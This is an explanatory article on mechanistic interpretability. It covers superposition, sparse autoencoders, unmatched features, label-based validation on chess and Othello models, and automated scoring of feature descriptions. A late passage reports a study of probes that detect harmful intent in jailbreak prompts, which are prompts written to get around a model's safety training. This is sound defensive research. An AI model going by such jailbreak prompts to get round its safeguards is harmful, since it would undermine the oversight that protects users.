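# Interpreting learned features that match no concept humans already have

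## What a learned feature is and what it means for one to match no human concept

Mechanistic interpretability is machine-learning research into what happens inside trained neural networks. A network processes an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, in a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Each position in a list is a neuron, its value for a given input is its activation, and the whole list is an activation vector. Researchers break these vectors down into features. A feature is a direction or unit in the network's internal activity that they treat as representing one thing, such as Arabic script or the color red. They usually check a feature against a concept, a quality that an input can have or lack and that someone could learn to recognize.

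Some features fail every such check. They activate on some inputs and not on others, but no existing label or description fits the pattern. These are unmatched features, and what they are depends a good deal on how researchers obtained them.

### Neurons and superposition

The neuron is the obvious unit to study, and in some networks it works well. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) points to neurons in the early layers of an image classifier that respond to curves and little else. Many other neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one in the image model Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

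Elhage and colleagues explain such neurons by superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, spread across several neurons. A space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Almost perpendicular directions overlap slightly, so an active feature looks like slight activity in the features whose directions overlap with its own. This interference does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because overlapping features then seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity they stored four, as two opposed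 pairs, and at 90% they stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, work through a smaller case with two neurons and three colours. Red gets the direction (1, 0), green gets (−1/2, √3/2) and blue gets (−1/2, −√3/2), which spaces them evenly around a circle. A mixed colour is the sum of its parts. Dark red, with amounts (1/3, 0, 0) of red, green and blue, lands on the point (1/3, 0). Salmon, with amounts (1, 2/3, 2/3), lands on the same point, because 1 − 1/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 and the second coordinates of green and blue cancel. The two neuron values therefore can't determine the three colour amounts on their own. But if no colour may contain more than two of the three ingredients, salmon is excluded and each point corresponds to exactly one allowed colour.

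Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that a simple readout can identify which of n features are active from d neurons, provided the features are sparse enough and their directions are suitably spread out. The readout succeeds with high probability when the expected number of active features is up to the order of d/log n. A guarantee that covers every possible combination of features holds only up to the order of √d active features.

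### The sparse autoencoder

If features are directions, someone still has to find them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train to rebuild the first network's activations from a few active features, chosen from a large dictionary. Write x for an activation vector and f for the list of feature activations, one number per dictionary entry. The encoder computes

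f = ReLU(E(x − c) + a)

and the decoder computes the reconstruction

x̂ = Df + c

where E and D are matrices, a and c are lists of constants, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The columns of D are the feature directions. Training adjusts all four to make this loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty on total feature activity. The researcher sets the penalty's weight λ and the dictionary size m. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes a common alternative, the TopK rule, which drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest feature activations for each input, setting the rest to zero.

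The colours show what the penalty does. Let the dictionary hold the three colour directions, let E compare the input with each of them, and set the constants to zero. For the activation (1/3, 0) the comparisons give 1/3, −1/6 and −1/6. ReLU removes the negatives, leaving red at 1/3, and the decoder rebuilds the input exactly. The salmon amounts would rebuild it exactly too. With λ = 0.1, however, the red reading costs 0.1 × 1/3, about 0.03, and the salmon reading costs 0.1 × 7/3, about 0.23, so the loss favours red. (An equal mix of red and green at full strength comes out less well: this encoder finds the right two features but at half their true strength, for a squared error of 1/4. Training keeps errors of this sort small on average.)

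If the colour behind the activation in the example were actually salmon, the autoencoder would still output dark red and the reconstruction would still be perfect. A low loss is therefore evidence that the dictionary describes the activations with few pieces, but not that the network itself uses those pieces.

Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors. One feature they examined closely responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens (words or pieces of words) but 81% of the tokens that activate the feature, and 98% of those that activate it strongly. The neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages, so examining neurons one at a time would have missed the feature.

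In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenged the premise behind all this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata attributes the tangled neurons of Inception v1 to architectural faults and weak tools, and reports that ordinary improvements to the architecture make 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Other groups report similar results. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and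 Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases.

Not everyone accepts the stronger conclusion. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to leave their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total, and the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. Linsefors (2026) takes a middle position in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expecting something like superposition in the residual stream, the running vector that a language model's layers read from and add to, but not in the neurons. Part of the disagreement is about how to count concepts. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that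 whether a neuron has one meaning or several can depend on what counts as a single concept.

The outcome determines which units researchers should study, and perhaps how many of those units will be hard to describe. But an unmatched feature poses the same puzzle whether it is one of the neuron poles that Cammarata could not yet explain or an SAE feature without a label.

### Human concepts and machine concepts

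Neither the encoder nor the loss refers to what people know, so a dictionary can include features that nobody recognises. Elhage and colleagues prefer a working definition of a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They considered defining features as concepts humans can understand, but rejected this because if AlphaFold, the protein-structure system, discovered an important chemical structure, people might well not understand it at first. Peng and colleagues instead define a feature as a number inside the network and a concept as a quality that a natural-language description can pick out. They call a feature interpretable if its values track a single concept.

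Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, presented the best-known picture of the gap in a 2022 keynote, which AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022) summarises. One circle, H, holds what humans can represent, and another, M, holds what a machine can represent. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) divides the circles into the overlap M ∩ H, the human-only part H − M, and the machine-only part M − H. The standard illustration of M − H is the program AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game of its 2016 Go match against the champion Lee Sedol, which baffled commentators and helped AlphaGo win the game.

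In a later talk, *Alignment and Interpretability*, Kim (2023) first drew the circles around two people from different cultures. The Korean word *jeong* means a non-romantic attachment, somewhere between liking and love, that only grows with time. A listener who lacks the word can learn the concept, but has to learn a good deal about Korean culture with it. Kim criticizes interpretability researchers, herself included, for working for years as if M − H were empty. Her example is the saliency map, which scores how much each pixel of an image matters to a network's prediction. In 2018 Kim and her colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and found that the resulting maps were virtually indistinguishable from the originals. The maps look familiar to people, but they cannot be evidence of what the network learned if they stay the same after all of its learning is erased.

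This picture simplifies the situation. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) expect that careful inspection would reveal differences between humans and machines even in the concepts that overlap. They cite the "sentiment neuron", a single unit that OpenAI researchers named for tracking the sentiment of reviews reasonably well. Its boundaries probably differ from those of the human concept in systematic ways. H also varies from person to person, since a cardiologist, a chess grandmaster and a speaker of Korean each have concepts that most people lack. Schut and colleagues include new connections between existing concepts in M − H, as well as entirely new concepts.

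### Four senses of "no human counterpart"

A claim that a feature has no human counterpart can therefore mean at least four things, and they need different evidence.

In the weakest sense, the feature is unlabelled because the concept is missing from the label set or database that the researcher used. This can happen with ordinary concepts. Bricken and colleagues could write a simple automatic test for Arabic script or DNA sequences, but they note that a test for text about fantasy games would be hard to write. People can recognise such text, but a feature for it would still match nothing in a label set that omits the concept.

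A feature can also be unforeseen, meaning that the researcher could not have specified the concept in advance but recognizes it when they see it. This is what Peng and colleagues mean by "unknown" when they argue that SAEs are better suited to finding unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. Their example is a researcher who understands surprise but did not know that it predicts clicks on a headline. They also discuss a case where the discovery was where a familiar concept appeared. A language model writing a couplet had just finished a line ending in "it", and a feature for "rabbit", the eventual rhyme, was active before the second line began.

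A stronger claim is that people can describe the feature only at length. Hewitt and colleagues accept that existing words may be enough to describe any concept, but the description could be "long and cumbersome". They compare this to having no word for "house" and having to explain the idea each time. Kim suggests that move 37 may be an example, since players may be able to explain it in retrospect, over pages of detail, but still do not know how to generalise from it. The chess concepts that Schut and colleagues extracted from the program AlphaZero also seem to fit this description, since they often combine familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways.

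The strongest claim is that people cannot grasp the feature at all, whatever the explanation or training. A new word for it would not help because, as Hewitt and colleagues stress, people can refer to a concept without understanding it. Their nearest candidates are adversarial examples, such as when changing one meaningless word in a prompt drastically alters the response. The claim is very hard to establish, because people may fail to learn a concept due to a poor explanation, the choice of people to teach or too little time, and a later attempt could always succeed.

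Most of the features researchers have published as novel are unlabelled or unforeseen. The positive results that Peng and colleagues survey are largely of this sort. The concepts their methods returned from news headlines and Congressional speeches include economic inequality, the national debt and cats. Such findings can be useful, and some are surprising, but they do not show that networks have concepts that people lack.

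### Three explanations of a feature nobody can label

Faced with an unmatched feature, a researcher has three explanations to choose from.

A feature that matches no human concept may be an artefact of the dictionary method or the data sample that the network does not use as a unit. SAE training does not rule this out. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that, because the autoencoder is trained only on activations, its features could in theory reflect structure in the training data that is irrelevant to what the network does. The researcher also chooses the dictionary size in advance, and it may not match the number of features in the network.

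The interpreter may instead have tried the wrong description. Bricken and colleagues report features that made no sense to them at first but that they understood after a closer look. Automated tools can also miss what a feature does because they examine only part of the evidence. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in the language model Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The existing automated description omits John because it covers only what activates the neuron, not what the neuron adds to the output. Cammarata found a similar error with a neuron for the *Titanic*. Its apparently unrelated activations often came just before the word "boat", but the tool examined only the preceding text.

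Or the feature may be a real and unfamiliar concept, one that the network uses and that people have not yet formed.

Experiments can partly separate these cases. If a feature is an artefact, changing its value inside the network should have little coherent effect on the output, and similar features may appear even when the same analysis runs on a network with random weights. If the description is wrong, a better tool, a wider set of examples or the right specialist should lead to a better one. If the feature represents an unfamiliar concept, it should affect the output consistently and continue to resist short descriptions, but people should be able to learn to recognise it from examples. It would therefore be difficult to tell a feature beyond all human grasp from an artefact by asking people, and the only evidence that it was not an artefact would be its effects inside the network.

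When a feature seems to match no human concept, past results give some reason to suspect the description first. Cammarata recalls that in 2023 the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' small model scored 0 out of 14 on their rubric for interpretability, and that an OpenAI project of the same year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The estimate for Qwen3-32B three years later is around 90%. Both the models and the criteria changed in between, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, better tools account for part of the difference, and many units may have looked meaningless in 2023 only because researchers had examined their inputs but not their outputs.

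## Validating features against concepts people already have

Researchers usually check whether a feature matches a known concept before asking whether it represents something unfamiliar. This check, called known-concept matching, compares the feature's activity with labels people have given to the data. The procedure is much the same for photographs, board games and, in the InterPLM project, proteins.

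### Scoring a match

The researcher starts with a set of inputs and a yes-or-no label for each, such as whether a photograph shows a bird. They run the inputs through the network and the sparse autoencoder and record how active each feature is. To compare this numerical activity with the yes-or-no labels, they choose a threshold and treat the feature as on when its activity is above it.

Two fractions then describe the match. Precision is the share of inputs with the label among those that turn the feature on. Recall is the share of inputs with the label that turn the feature on. The F1 score combines them:

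F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score combines precision and recall, and it is high only when both are high. If the concept is "bird", a feature that is on for a single bird photograph and nothing else has perfect precision but almost no recall. A feature that is always on has perfect recall but poor precision.

In an invented set of 10,000 photographs, 1,000 show birds. One feature fires only on beaks, which are visible in 400 of the bird photographs and nowhere else, so it has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.4 against the label "bird", for an F1 of 0.57. Another feature fires on branches against open sky. It is on for 1,500 photographs, 900 of which include a bird, so it has a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.9, for an F1 of 0.72. A researcher who ranks features by F1 would call the second one the bird feature and might discard the first, even though the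 first would have an F1 of 1 against the label "beak".

The label can also be narrower than the feature. If 50 of the 1,000 birds are sparrows, a perfect bird feature scores only about 0.1 against the label "sparrow". A low F1 can therefore mean either that the feature is incoherent or that a good feature was tested against a label that is too broad or too narrow.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the same labels, using the network's activations directly instead of SAE features. It multiplies each number in the activation vector by a weight, adds up the results and predicts that the concept is present if the total is high enough. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the concept that a weighted sum can extract. It does not show that the network uses this information, or that any SAE feature corresponds to the concept. Because probes are trained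 on the labels and SAEs are not, probes usually serve as the benchmark for SAE features.

### Dictionaries for chess and Othello

Nobody has a complete list of the concepts in ordinary text, but a program can work out every fact about a board game from the moves. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used this in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* to score SAEs on two small language models, one trained only on lists of chess moves and the other only on lists of Othello moves. They trained more than 500 SAEs for each game. Their main labels record which piece is on which square, giving 768 properties in chess (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares) and 128 in Othello.

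Their first metric, coverage, finds the feature with the highest F1 for each property and averages those scores:

coverage = average over properties of (best F1 that any feature achieves)

A feature counts as "on" when its activity exceeds a set fraction of its maximum. The fraction is chosen by trying ten values from 0 to 0.9 and keeping the best.

The second metric, board reconstruction, penalizes narrow features less. It uses 1,000 games to find every feature with a precision of at least 0.95 for a given property, regardless of recall. On another 1,000 games, it predicts that the property holds whenever any of those features is on. The beak feature would meet the precision threshold for "bird", and together with features for wings and tails it might identify birds quite well.

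The best scores that Karvonen and colleagues obtained were:

| Score | SAE on a network with random weights | SAE on the trained network | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The gap between coverage and reconstruction would make sense if many features respond to particular arrangements of pieces. When such a feature is active, there is reliably a knight on f3, for example, but the feature is inactive in most positions with a knight there. Some features were also more abstract than the square-by-square labels. One chess feature responded to a rook threatening a queen anywhere on the board.

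The first column of scores is a random baseline. Coverage takes the best of thousands of features for each property, so some will match by luck or because of simple facts about the input. In Othello, a network that has learned nothing still gets 0.27, so the coverage score of 0.52 is less impressive than it looks. Reconstruction scores can also mislead. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that reconstruction reaches 0.52 at the first layer of the chess model if pieces still on their starting squares count, even though probes find little information about the board there. Presumably a feature that tracks the opening gets credit for every piece that has not moved yet.

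Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics depend on which properties researchers thought to list. A longer list helps only up to a point. In the master's thesis *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) defined roughly 700 yes-or-no properties for Othello on a 6 × 6 board. Zhang then fitted decision trees, which combine properties through a series of questions, to predict when each feature is on. The features came from SAEs and from transcoders, a variant that predicts the output of one component of the network from that component's input. In the first layer, 58.1% of transcoder features had a tree with an F1 above 0.99, but in the sixth and last layer only 1.8% did.

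Zhang then tried random forests, which pool many trees, to see whether the individual trees were too weak. The list of 700 properties was the problem for 13 to 20% of features, which no combination of those properties described adequately. These features went unmatched even though the game has very simple rules and the network predicts legal moves with 99.6% accuracy. About 71% of the transcoder features in the last layer had a high F1 score, above 0.9, but Zhang judges most of their trees too deep and complex for people to really understand.

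### Mine and theirs

Earlier work on the Othello network that Karvonen and colleagues studied had already shown how much can depend on the choice of labels. Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained the network for *Emergent World Representations* (2022) to predict the next legal move in 20 million randomly played games. It received each game as a list of squares, with no information about the board, the discs or the rules. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorization could not explain this, because a version trained only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves did nearly as well.

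To test whether the network kept track of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, with error rates of at least 20%, compared with roughly 27 to 29% for probes on a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks, reduced the error rate to 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

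In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same network but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. In their tests, linear probes for black, white and empty had levelled off at 75% accuracy, while linear probes for mine, yours and empty reached 99.6%. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda attributes this to the network playing both sides, so that it represents whether "this cell has my colour".

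A linear probe cannot tell whether a disc is black or white from whose turn it is and whether the disc belongs to the player about to move. Let m be 1 if the disc belongs to that player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black exactly when m × t = 1. A linear probe that can read m and t computes am + bt + c, which must be positive for black and negative for white. The two black cases (m and t both 1, or both −1) give a + b + c and −a − b + c. Both must be positive, so their sum, 2c, must be positive. The two white cases give a − b + c and −a + b + c. Both must be negative, but they also add up to 2c, so no choice of weights works. A nonlinear probe can multiply m by t, which is why Li and colleagues found the board with one.

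The same error would sharply lower a feature's F1 score. If black and white are equally likely to hold a square and equally likely to move next, a perfect feature for "my disc is here" scores about 0.5 against the label "black disc". Karvonen and colleagues already knew which labels fitted, so they were able to avoid the problem by using only positions where white was about to move, in which "mine" always means white.

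Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network uses these directions. They pushed its activity towards "mine" or "yours" for one square and compared its predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 2.72 errors without the push and 0.10 with it, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed.

Even a match this strong leaves questions about how the network works. Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game the network often settles on the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the first one from which the whole board can be read, so it must have some other way of finding them. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) shows that the 192 probe directions (three for each of 64 squares) can be rebuilt from one vector per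 square, one vector per label and a rule for combining them. The resulting probe is as accurate as the linear ones with 58% as many parameters. A researcher who matched each direction to a label might have counted 192 separate concepts, but the network may have something closer to a coordinate system. Vafa and colleagues found that a version of the network trained on championship games would predict a move after one sequence of play and reject it after another that led to the same board. Drawing on that work, *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) concludes that a probe may read the board almost perfectly from a network that has probably memorised statistics about sequences.

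### Names from a fixed list

For images, researchers can match features to words without labelling any pictures. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, in *Discover-then-Name*, use CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions that turns both into vectors in the same space. They train an SAE on CLIP's image vectors, then compare each feature's direction with the vectors for the 20,000 most common English words. The feature's name is the word whose vector points most nearly the same way:

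name of feature = the word v in the list with the highest cosine similarity to the feature's direction

The naming formula often works. Features named "asleep" and "striped" respond to suitable pictures even in datasets the SAE wasn't trained on. But the formula always picks a word from the list, even when none fits well. It named two features "tree", though one responded to Christmas trees and the other to trees in fields. When Rao and colleagues added "christmas tree" and "tree in field" to the list, each feature got the more specific name. When they instead removed "bridge", two bridge features were named "prague" and "lisbon", after cities with a prominent arch bridge and a prominent suspension bridge, respectively.

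A feature for a concept without a word would get a wrong name in the same way. The only warning sign is a low similarity score. Rao and colleagues asked people to judge features with high, middling and low scores, and the low-scoring features tended to respond to less consistent sets of images. The researchers suggest that some of these features match no consistent human concept. Other features responded to consistent images but still had poor names, so a researcher cannot tell from a low score whether the feature is incoherent or the word for it is missing.

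### The charge of confirmation bias

Hewitt and colleagues argue that incomplete lists are only part of the problem, because researchers also want to find exciting, human-like structure in networks and are poor judges of whether they have found it. They agree that "sentiment" is not a bad label for the sentiment neuron at first glance, but say it invites people to treat every disagreement between the neuron and human ratings as noise. They would call the concept sentiment_M, with M for machine, as a reminder that nobody has yet worked out how it differs from the human concept. They also ask why the safety teams at leading labs are not using high-level concepts of safety from inside models, if researchers have already found them.

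The criticism that validating features against existing concepts favors the familiar seems fair, though limited. Anyone who keeps only the features that match known concepts will describe a network made of familiar parts, whatever it contains.

The case for validating features against known concepts is mostly practical. No one has a list of the true features of a language model, and known labels are the only substitute that is easy to obtain. Researchers disagree when they inspect features by eye, and reconstruction error and sparsity measure how compactly a dictionary describes the activations, not whether its features are the true ones. Karvonen and colleagues found that dictionaries with 4,096 and 8,192 features looked equally good on the usual label-free measures, but the board labels showed that the larger ones were better. Researchers can also use labels to find their own mistakes.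 Black and white failed as linear labels in Othello, but Nanda and colleagues could easily test another pair because a program could relabel every position.

It is reasonable to treat a high score as good evidence that a feature is related to a concept, but not that the two are identical. A low score is much weaker evidence that the feature is meaningless.

### Known and unknown concepts

One way to test whether SAE features capture familiar concepts well is to use them for tasks that involve those concepts. Peng and colleagues summarise two large tests from 2025 in which other methods did as well or better. Kantamneni and colleagues assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and trained classifiers on the activations of the language model Gemma 2 9B. Classifiers that used SAE features did no better than classifiers that used the raw activations,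 even when examples were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts on the smaller Gemma 2 2B. Four simple methods, including asking a language model whether the concept was there, beat the SAE at detecting a concept in a text. For steering, which means making a model's answers express a concept, prompting and further training both worked better than turning up an SAE feature.

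Peng and colleagues do not find this surprising. An SAE rebuilds the activations imperfectly, so its features contain less information than the activations themselves, and developers train language models to follow instructions, so prompting is hard to beat. Their main point is that all these tasks supply the concept in advance. A probe can't be trained for a concept that nobody has thought of, whereas an SAE produces a list of candidates without being told what to look for. Discovery also tolerates sloppy features. Once a feature has suggested that headlines about some topic attract more clicks, the researcher can label the headlines for that topic directly and test the idea without the SAE. If the feature was unreliable, the test will show it. (Peng and colleagues add that newer SAE methods are doing better on known concepts too, so the results of 2025 may not last.)

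This is a good argument for using SAEs to generate hypotheses, but the "unknown" concepts here are familiar ones that researchers didn't anticipate. In the main studies, a language model describes each selected feature in words, and the description becomes the hypothesis. A feature that is hard to describe would be of little use at that step.

In 2025 an interpretability team at Google DeepMind (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues) trained probes to detect harmful intent in prompts and tested them on new kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They expected probes built on a few SAE features to handle the new jailbreaks better, because a few clean concepts should leave less room for accidental patterns. Instead, ordinary linear probes remained nearly perfect, while the SAE probes did well on familiar prompts but worse on new ones. In an exchange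 that accompanies the post, a member of the team recalls that SAEs were supposed to find unknown concepts, represent them crisply and ideally leave nothing out. The team member says that finding unknown concepts "remains promising but is a weaker claim alone", and that "a complete, crisp decomposition into interpretable concepts should have worked better".

Sam Marks, who co-wrote the board-game study, disagrees that the experiment tests this. He thinks that even an SAE that broke the activations down perfectly might not give probes that generalise much better than ordinary ones. He seems right about harmful intent, but the board games support the team's conclusion more directly. There, linear probes recovered 98% or more of the board and no SAE matched them, so the dictionaries were missing information that the network had. They presumably miss unfamiliar concepts as well, so a concept's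 absence from a dictionary is poor evidence that the network lacks it.

Another commenter suggests that the SAE may have found the model's own concept, which they call "schmarmful" intent, and that it matches the human concept in nearly every case. The SAE probe would then lose to a probe trained on human labels for the same reason that the beak feature lost to branches and sky. The commenter proposes predicting what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse a request, instead of what a human labeller would say. A feature for the model's own concept ought to have the advantage on that test.

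## Having a language model describe a feature and scoring the description

Auto-interpretation starts from the feature, so unlike known-concept matching, it isn't limited to concepts that someone has already labeled. One language model, the explainer, reads passages where a feature is active and describes what they have in common. Another, the scorer, uses the description to predict where else the feature will be active. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this method in 2023, using GPT-4 to describe the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2. Researchers now run versions of it on whole SAE dictionaries, and the public website Neuronpedia hosts many of the resulting descriptions.

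### Sampling and describing

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), Paulo, Mallen and colleagues built an open-source version of the pipeline. They ran 10 million tokens of web text through a language model and its SAE and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature they picked 40 passages of 32 tokens each, including weak and moderate activations as well as strong ones. They marked the active tokens, listed the strength of each activation, and asked the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, to write a short description of the feature based on the passages. They estimated the cost at about $200 per million features.

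The explainer receives only passages that activate the feature. The scorer then receives both activating passages and passages with zero activation, and has to tell them apart. In their main comparisons, Paulo and colleagues scored each description on 100 activating passages, ten from each tenth of the activation range, and 100 passages on which the feature was inactive.

### Three scores

Bills and colleagues used a score called simulation. The scorer reads the description and predicts how active the feature will be on every token. The score is the correlation between the predictions p and the actual activations a:

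r = Σ(p − p̄)(a − ā) / √(Σ(p − p̄)² × Σ(a − ā)²)

Here p̄ and ā are the averages, and the sums run over the tokens. Suppose a feature has activations of 0, 0, 0, 8 and 2 on the words "They kept a buffer zone". A scorer that predicts 10 for "buffer" and 0 for the rest scores 0.97. If it predicts 10 for "zone" instead, it scores 0, although it missed the peak by only one word.

Paulo and colleagues argue that it matters more to tell active passages from inactive ones, because an SAE feature is inactive almost everywhere. In their detection test, the scorer reads whole passages and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in each. With equal numbers of active and inactive passages, the share of correct answers is

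detection score = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of active passages that the scorer accepts. Specificity is the share of inactive passages that it rejects. Guessing gives 0.5. Fuzzing works the same way, except that some tokens in each passage are marked and the scorer decides whether those tokens activate the feature.

Fuzzing and detection cost at most a fifth as much as simulation, and their scores correlate about as well with human ratings. The rank correlation with people's ratings of how well descriptions fitted passages was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, the median description scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, while descriptions assigned to features at random scored 0.51 on both.

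### One feature with two descriptions

The description of one feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 9B depended heavily on which passages the explainer was given. Given only the passages that activated the feature most strongly, the explainer described it as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. That description scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. Given passages from the whole range of activation strengths, the explainer added "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and the scores rose to 0.95 and 0.93.

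On 200 passages, a detection score of 0.74 means 148 correct answers and 0.93 means 186. The split between the two kinds of error isn't reported, but suppose that with the first description the scorer correctly rejected 97 of the 100 inactive passages and recognized only 51 of the 100 active ones. The score would be (0.51 + 0.97) / 2 = 0.74, and most of the errors would be active passages about Buffy and film buffs, which readers wouldn't associate with "buffer". The feature seems to depend at least partly on spelling, not only on the familiar concept.

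A wider sample of passages can also make the description worse. The passages that most strongly activated one feature in layer 32 produced a description about food, often leftovers, that scored 0.89 on both fuzzing and detection. Passages from the feature's whole activation range produced a vague description about words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection. A researcher who had tried only the second sample would have counted the feature as unmatched.

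### Describing what a feature does to the output

Some features are easier to describe by their effects than by the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words related to reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description. Across their sample, features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly better descriptions of their effects, though the correlation was weak.

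*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) proposed two ways to describe a feature by its effect on the model's output, both of which take little compute. The first multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix the model uses to turn its last activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The feature most promotes the tokens with the highest scores and most suppresses those with the lowest. The second sets the feature to a high value on 32 random prompts and records which tokens' scores change the most. In both cases, an explainer turns the list of tokens into a description.

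The researchers then tested the descriptions in two ways. In the input test, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. In the output test, the researchers turned up the feature and, separately, two random features while the model wrote text. A judge then picked the text that best fitted the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. Descriptions based on inputs usually did better on the first test, and descriptions based on outputs usually did better on the second. The gap was sometimes only a few percentage points and at most 15 to 30. Combining the two kinds of description gave the best results on both tests.

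A description of what activates a feature can differ from a description of what the feature promotes, and the two can still make sense together. One feature is active on sentences about competition in business and promotes the word "war", which fits phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two descriptions for each of 100 features whose descriptions had passed both tests, and found no clear relation in 13% of cases.

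Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, found a larger gap. They took 215 features with reliable descriptions of both what activates the feature and what it promotes, and judged that the two descriptions expressed the same concept in only 29.3% of cases. In 63.7%, the concepts differed but had an understandable link, as when a feature that responds to tourism promotes Malibu, Kauai and Puglia. The remaining 7% had no established link. One of these features responds to the word "progress" and promotes British usage such as "whilst" and "enquiry". It could represent an unfamiliar concept even though its inputs and outputs are familiar, or it could be an artifact of the dictionary, and we can't tell which from the descriptions alone. The 35 features that Liu and colleagues excluded from their original 250, because at least one description failed, would be the most relevant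 to the study of unmatched features.

Output descriptions can also help activate features that stayed inactive on all the sampled text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used them to write prompts for 1,850 features that Neuronpedia listed as dead, meaning never active on its data. The prompts activated 62% of the features from the residual stream, but only 9.1% of the features from the model's MLP layers. Because the method describes everything in tokens, Gur-Arieh and colleagues expect it to struggle with features that are hard to express in words, such as those that track a token's position.

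### Agents that test their own descriptions

A standard explainer writes its description once and gets no feedback on whether it is right. More recent systems let the explainer test and revise its descriptions. In Han, Xu and colleagues' *SAGE* (2025), GPT-5 proposes four descriptions of a feature, writes a test sentence for each and checks how strongly the sentence activates the feature. It then accepts, rejects or revises each description and repeats the process. For example, Neuronpedia described one feature in Qwen3-4B as negative contractions with "n't", but the agent found that the feature responded to "can't" and had zero activation on "won't" and "don't".

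Han and colleagues measured how reliably text written from a description activated the feature. Their agent outscored the Neuronpedia method in all 12 combinations of model and layer, with 10 features tested in each. The largest gain was in layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20B, where the score rose from 0.12 to 0.67. In the same layer of Qwen3-4B, the agent scored only 0.28, so most features there lacked a description good enough for writing text that reliably activated them.

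Liu and colleagues' agent also has to find where a feature stops. Its input score combines the share of passages that activate the feature when they should (A) with the share of near misses that leave it inactive (B):

input score = 2AB / (A + B)

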